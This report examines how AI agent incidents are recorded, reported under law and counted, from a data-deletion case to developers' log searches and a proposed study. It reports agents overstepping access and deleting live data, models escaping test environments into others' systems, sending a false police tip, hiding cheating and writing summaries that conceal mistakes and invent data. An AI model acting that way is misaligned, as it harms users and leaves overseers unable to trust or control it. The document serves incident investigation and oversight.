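| 3 | Outcome | Incident: loss of live data, which Railway later recovered | Filled |
| 4 | Sequence | Login mismatch in a test environment; agent found a token and deleted a storage volume | Filled |
| 5 | Model | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor; no settings or Cursor version | Partly filled |
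| 6 | People | Crane created the token; role of whoever set the task unclear | Partly filled |
| 7 | Instructions | One rule, which the agent quoted afterwards | Partly filled |
| 8 | Adversary | None reported | Unknown |
| 9 | Permissions | Full account access, through a token in an unrelated file | Filled |
| 10 | Controls | Undo period for the API: absent. Backup: worked in part. Restricted token: absent according to Crane, available according to Railway | Filled, with one dispute |
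| 11 | Earlier warnings | Railway's dashboard had an undo period; a customer had already lost data through the API | Filled |
| 12 | Earlier events | Deletion on 13 April: same mechanism and missing control | Filled |
| 13 | Exposure | – | Empty |
| 14 | Reruns | – | Empty |
| 15 | Evidence | – | Empty |
| 16 | Corrective action | API deletions reversible for 48 hours, announced on 1 May | Filled |
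| 17 | Follow-up | – | Empty |

Most of the fields about controls are filled in, but few of those needed to judge the model are. An outsider can therefore show that the undo period was missing, but can't tell whether Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually likely to delete the volume. A collection of such records would make missing controls look more important than models, partly because it would contain better evidence about controls.

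The right repair depends on how the dispute over tokens is resolved. If Railway had no restricted tokens, it needed to build them. If they existed but customers did not find them, it needed to change the page where customers create tokens.

The form includes the 13 April deletion because the field for earlier events doesn't require an agent to have been involved. A customer apparently sent that command, so a register limited to control incidents would omit the deletion, which is the best evidence that the same gap could harm another customer.

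Railway could fill some of the empty fields. Since the fix, each API deletion that a customer reverses is a possible near miss, so Railway could count the reversals and divide by the total number of API deletions. It might not know which deletions came from agents. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* cites a survey for the security company Aembit in which 68% of organisations could not accurately distinguish agents' activity from people's. In a Salt Labs survey, only 12.5% of organisations could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome. Both companies benefit from concern about agents, but their findings suggest that many organisations could not complete the form.

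Reruns would also require evidence that Crane and Railway did not publish, including the model's settings and the full text it received. Participants in a NIST workshop recommended better preservation of evidence from AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

### Explanations written by the model

A record should include an agent's explanation of what it did, such as the PocketOS agent's claim that it guessed, but only as a statement to check. It should also quote the question that prompted the explanation and say when it was asked, since the wording and timing can both affect the answer.

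Reasoning that a model wrote before acting is usually better evidence than an answer it gives afterwards. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI models that wrote about cheating on a test before they did it. But they cite other research showing that written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reaches its output. Training can also make the reasoning less informative. In one study they describe, penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide the behaviour.

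Notes that an agent writes during a task can also mislead. When an agent runs out of room for text, it may write a summary and continue from that. IT-Online reports that OpenAI found many copies of its model GPT-5.6 Sol had, during training, added instructions to these summaries to conceal mistakes from the user. Some of the instructions were to invent missing historical data without disclosing it. An investigator who relied on such a summary to learn what happened could repeat the concealment. The record should still preserve the summary in full, because it is excellent evidence of what the model received next.

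Logs from other systems are a better check because the agent usually doesn't write them. Railway's servers, for example, could show which command arrived and which token authorised it, whatever the agent said afterwards. TechRadar's opinion piece recommends treating an agent's account as a claim and keeping records where the agent can't access them.

Reruns can test explanations that depend on the agent's motives or beliefs, which server logs don't record. If the PocketOS agent deleted the volume because it misjudged the token's reach, telling it clearly that the token could delete live data should make deletion much rarer in reruns. If the agent deletes the volume just as often, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.

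### Privacy and trade secrets

The most informative logs are often the hardest to share. PocketOS's logs could contain its customers' bookings, and the agent's complete instructions could reveal how Cursor's product works. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting as little personal data as possible and replacing names with codes. They acknowledge that people can sometimes still be identified, and that collecting less data makes it harder to trace an incident.

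Careful redaction can preserve most of what investigators need. The report can leave out the PocketOS token itself, but it should include where the agent found the token and what actions the token allowed. A developer could also number each version of its system prompt, so that outsiders could see whether two incidents involved the same instructions without reading them.

Investigators will sometimes need the originals. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work at the developer's offices or through a restricted connection to the model. This protects trade secrets, but the public then has to trust the investigators' conclusions, and even those may stay private for legal reasons. The National Law Review article, by a law firm, advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal protection against disclosure.

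Logs must also still exist when somebody asks for them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. The median delay between an agent's first action and public disclosure was 70 days in Manifold's list. If nobody had extended the default period, the logs would have been deleted before most of those incidents became public. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues propose a standard retention period that developers can extend after an incident, with longer periods for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account.

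## Collecting AI agent records across organisations

One organisation rarely sees enough agent failures to explain them. If it uses only one model and one set of controls, it can't tell from its own records whether another model would have failed less often or another control would have caught the error. That comparison requires records from many organisations. These currently come from press reports, legal notifications, voluntary reports, developers' logs and outside investigations, each of which misses different failures.

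### Databases built from press reports

Public databases are the easiest records to consult. The OECD's monitor collects cases from international news, while the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also accept submissions. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions. These databases can include failures that a company would have preferred to keep quiet, but only after someone outside the company has heard of them. They will also contain few near misses, even where their rules allow them.

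The totals also depend on who compiles them. According to the opinion piece in TechRadar, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation between July and October 2026. The piece's own tally was over 80. Manifold Security's list, which has different rules for inclusion, had 59 incidents at the end of October.

Comparing two lists can give a rough idea of how many incidents both have missed:

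estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both lists

Suppose a press database has 60 incidents, a confidential reporting scheme has 80, and 20 appear in both. The estimated total is 60 × 80 / 20 = 240, but the two lists together contain only 120. The formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. But dramatic incidents are likely to reach both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Two lists compiled from the same newspapers would be almost no help in estimating how many incidents those newspapers missed.

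### Legal duties to report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them, to report serious incidents, but not near misses, to the authorities. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an incident is serious if it causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident.

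It is less clear when this duty begins in practice. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before Article 73's start date of 2 August. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), it postponed the obligations for high-risk uses, such as employment and critical infrastructure, to 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in products to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III.

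Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the delay may not cover it. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Chapter III. A provider could argue that it has no high-risk systems to report on until December 2027, and an authority could reply that Article 73 has applied since August 2026. Older systems may be exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the postponed requirements will cover a system already on the market only if somebody substantially modifies it after the new date.

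Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Some companies may report even when unsure whether they must. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a post on a training company's website, describes a filing that the act may not have required.

In September 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance and a standard reporting template (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, objected that the draft assumed one AI system and one occurrence per incident. That assumption could hide repeated failures. If an agent makes the same small ordering error at 500 clinics, no single error may be serious enough to report, but together the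 errors could leave a region short of a drug.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury caused by tampering with or theft of a model, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth kind requires no harm, so the law covers one narrow type of near miss. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke such behaviour doesn't count.

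New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues note that its final version adopts California's definition, so it covers the same near misses. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour reporting deadline.

These laws would have covered few of the best-known agent incidents. Replit's and PocketOS's agents destroyed data but injured nobody, and writing software is not among the high-risk uses that Mondaq lists. Anthropic's four incidents caused no reported injuries either. Anthropic also found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, so California's deception clause probably wouldn't apply.

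A short reporting deadline also cannot make a company notice a failure sooner, because it generally starts when the company learns of the failure. TechRadar's contributor writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach by one of its agents, and that Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. Organisations typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days, so a victim may not hear about a breach until the logs are about to be deleted or are already gone.

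### Voluntary reporting in the United States

Under the voluntary practices of October 2026, organisations should meet their legal duties first and then share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that an organisation should check whether similar agents were involved or had the same control failure. These checks could reveal repeated failures that nobody would otherwise report. The practices mainly address organisations that train or test agents, so they are less likely to produce reports from ordinary businesses that use agents.

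| Source | Does it admit near misses? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only deception that materially increases catastrophic risk |
| US voluntary practices | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Yes |
| AIAAIC Repository | Yes, once they are public |
| OECD monitor | As "hazards", separately from incidents |

NIST also plans further work after a May 2026 workshop attended by more than 400 people. MeriTalk reports that NIST will update its main guidance on incident response and may add a part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST also plans to set up a community for exchanging lessons, convene a group on monitoring and containing agents, and examine what reports and logs should contain. It has set no deadlines. ExecutiveGov lists a common format among the participants' recommendations, and this would probably do the most to make records comparable.

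Developers also have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with a mandate to set up secure ways for them to exchange information. Its workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish this exchange from formal reports to governments and warn against rules that would accidentally make sharing trigger a duty to report. The concern is reasonable, since a company that fears an investigation may share nothing. But a channel open only to developers can't collect reports of near misses from the businesses that use their agents, and outsiders can't check what developers have learned through it.

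### Aviation's confidential reports

The usual model for voluntary reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning those at other airlines.

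The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA began running it in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA an account of what went wrong, on a form with a strip for their name and contact details. NASA's analysts can phone the reporter for more information. NASA then returns the strip as proof of the report and keeps no copy. The analysts also remove airline names and other identifying details before adding the account to a public database.

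Reporters have two kinds of legal protection. The FAA may not use a report to punish its author, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still find that the person broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and they had no other violation on record in the previous five years.

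Charles Billings and William Cheaney found in *Information Transfer Problems in the Aviation System* (1981) that over 70% of some 28,000 reports from the aviation reporting system's first five years involved problems in passing on information, mostly by voice. Thousands of reports from different people described the same difficulty, which was a good reason to examine how pilots and controllers confirm instructions rather than only telling individuals to listen more carefully.

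The 70% was a share of reports, so nobody can convert it into a rate of errors per flight. Suppose pilots make 3,000 altitude errors a year and report 10% of them. If a safety campaign persuades them to report 15%, the number of reports rises from 300 to 450, even if they make no more errors than before. NASA warns users of the database about this problem. If the accounts are true, 300 reports of separate events still show that at least 300 events happened.

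A similar scheme for AI agents should remove different details from its reports. NASA deletes pilots' names, so researchers can't use its database to see whether one pilot was involved in ten of the events. An AI scheme could remove the names of customers and staff but keep the exact model version, so that researchers could test whether the same version was involved in repeated failures. The version would often identify the developer, but the reporter would usually be one of the developer's many customers, whose identities are easier to conceal.

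Immunity would be harder to copy. The FAA can promise not to punish a pilot because it is the authority that would impose the punishment, but a company that reports an agent's failure may face several regulators and lawsuits from its customers. The National Law Review article notes that the October practices do not address legal privilege, which can keep documents out of court. It also predicts that the practices will become a standard for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to report as little as possible.

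### Developers' searches of their own logs

Developers can find failures that nobody has reported. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test records, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might have stayed unknown for much longer.

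That search, which covered 141,006 runs, relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR's independent investigation, and discovered a fourth incident dating from January. The company therefore found the gap in its search by preparing for the investigation, before the investigation had produced any findings.

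Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The two searches show why a failure rate depends on exposure.

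| Runs or transcripts searched | Number | Runs in the known incidents | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in which Claude might have reached the internet | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| All transcripts in the second search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, but Claude had not become any safer. Most of the added transcripts probably came from situations where this kind of failure was impossible. The first rate is closer to what a company needs to know before running another hacking test, although it omits the transcripts that the first search missed.

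A large search can still miss incidents. The second search found all four known cases again, which is reassuring, but a method that detects only half of all incidents would do the same one time in 16. Checking a random sample of the rejected transcripts would not help much either. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, as many as one in 1,000 of all rejected transcripts, or about 470,000, could still contain one.

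A better check is to hide invented incidents among the transcripts. If the search finds 190 out of 200, it probably misses about 5% of incidents that resemble them. The invented incidents need to vary, because a scan for web addresses could miss an agent that deletes files on an internal network. The results may also depend on what the reviewers count as severe. Anthropic published its results on 9 September. According to TechRadar's contributor, one of Anthropic's models had sent a false tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days, until late September. The search may not have included that run, or Claude may have judged it less serious than the other incidents.

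The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs (8%), according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. These were hacking tests with internet access and with some safeguards switched off, so the 8% rate can't be used to predict how often a company's coding or office agent will exceed its instructions.

The average also appears to combine very different rates for different models. Anthropic counted unauthorised actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. If those nine are among the institute's ten, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 21% of its runs and the other models in about 1% of theirs. An investigator who had only the combined figure would miss the best evidence in the data that failures were linked to a particular model.

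Developers' logs are also limited because they record what an agent tried to do but often not the result. A developer may see that an agent sent a command to delete a storage volume, but only the customer or its hosting company knows whether the volume held live data. Developers also decide what to search for and what to publish.

### Independent investigators

Outside investigators can question those decisions only if they have access. METR's access to Anthropic's transcripts and employees depends on a contract. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, can demand evidence by law, and parties to a lawsuit can't use its reports to claim damages. Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* describes a 2021 workshop at Harvard on creating a similar body to investigate cyberattacks.

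A board that investigates AI incidents could combine a developer's logs with those of the affected organisations, which neither side can easily do alone. Its investigations would be too slow and expensive for ordinary near misses, so it would mainly cover severe failures. It would still need another source of data to determine how often controls work.

### Counting repeats of one model's failure

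Anyone who combines records from several sources needs a rule for counting repeats. Anthropic's misconfigured tests, for example, could reasonably count as one gap, four incidents or seven failed runs.

Whether incidents are counted by affected company or by distinct cause can change which explanation appears to account for more of them. Suppose a faulty model update causes agents to delete data at 60 companies. In the same year, 40 other companies each have an incident that exposes a different missing control. If every affected company counts as one incident, the update accounts for 60% of the total. If each distinct cause counts once, it accounts for one of 41, or about 2%. The 60% measures the update's share of the harm, and the 2% measures its share of the problems that need fixing.

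The best solution is to keep both counts. Reviewers should record one incident for each affected organisation and list all the failed runs within it. They should give a shared group number to incidents with the same model version and mechanism, and another to incidents with the same missing control. An incident can belong to both groups. If a failure happens again after an organisation has completed its fix, reviewers should record it as a new incident, even if it belongs to an existing group.

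Repeats also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated incidents. If incidents come in groups of equal size, statisticians can estimate how many independent incidents they are worth:

effective number = incidents / (1 + (group size − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar incidents in the same group are, from 0 (no more similar than any others) to 1 (identical). With 100 incidents in groups of 20 and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number of incidents is 100 / 10.5, or about 9.5. A researcher who treated them as 100 independent cases would be far too confident about any difference between models.

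### A feasible study

A one-year study of 30 organisations could directly compare the effects of models and controls on repeated failures. Each organisation would use agents that can change live systems and give every agent its own login, so that the logs separate agents' commands from people's. A neutral body, such as a university, would receive the records and replace the names of organisations and staff with codes, but keep the exact model versions. Each person would always have the same code, so researchers could also test whether failures follow the people who set the tasks. Developers would supply the text their models had received.

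Software would record every risky command, including those that did no harm and those that a control stopped. A command is risky if it deletes live data, changes who has access or publishes something. If each organisation's agents issued 10,000 risky commands a month, the study would cover 3.6 million. If 0.1% of these were errors and controls let 5% of the errors through, there would be 3,600 errors, of which 180 would cause failures. People would review all 180 failures and random samples of 400 errors that controls had stopped and 1,000 other commands. Researchers would also plant invented errors in copies of the logs to see how many the software overlooked.

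When either of two models could do a task, software would choose between them at random. The organisations would also introduce a new control, such as a block on deleting live data without a person's approval, in random order over the year. This is fairer than withholding the control from half of them. Organisations that urgently need it would install it immediately and stay out of that comparison.

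The study would need about 75 independent failures to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model or the new control halves the failure rate. The expected 180 failures would be enough unless repeats reduced the effective number by more than about 58%. Detecting whether the control works better for one model than the other would require a larger study.

Two coders would label the causes independently, without knowing which model or organisation was involved or how much harm followed. For each case, they would record whether the model departed from its instructions and whether a control that the organisation had planned or already used elsewhere was absent, off, bypassed or ineffective. Both could be true. The coders would first practise on 50 other cases. The researchers would publish Cohen's kappa for each judgement, calculated before a third person settled any disagreements. The labels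 would help explain the results, but the random comparisons would provide the main evidence on causes.

The researchers would publish their criteria before collecting any data. These are reasonable ones.

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| One model fails at least twice as often as the other on comparable tasks, and the new control makes little difference | Error by the model |
| The models fail about equally often, and the new control at least halves failures with both | Missing control |
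| Changing the model and adding the control each halve failures | Both, so cost should decide which to change first |
| Neither change matters, but failures follow a few of the people who set tasks, even after allowing for exposure | Error by users, or unusually difficult tasks |
| Neither change matters, and failures are concentrated in a few organisations | A local condition, possibly another missing control |

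The two models should come from different developers so they are less likely to share a weakness. Rerunning a sample of the failures with a third model would help check whether they do.

Organisations that volunteer will probably have better logs and stronger controls than most. Random assignment would still allow a fair comparison between the two models within these organisations, but the overall failure rate would probably be lower than in businesses generally. The study might also underestimate how much the new control would help a company with few other controls, where more errors would reach it.
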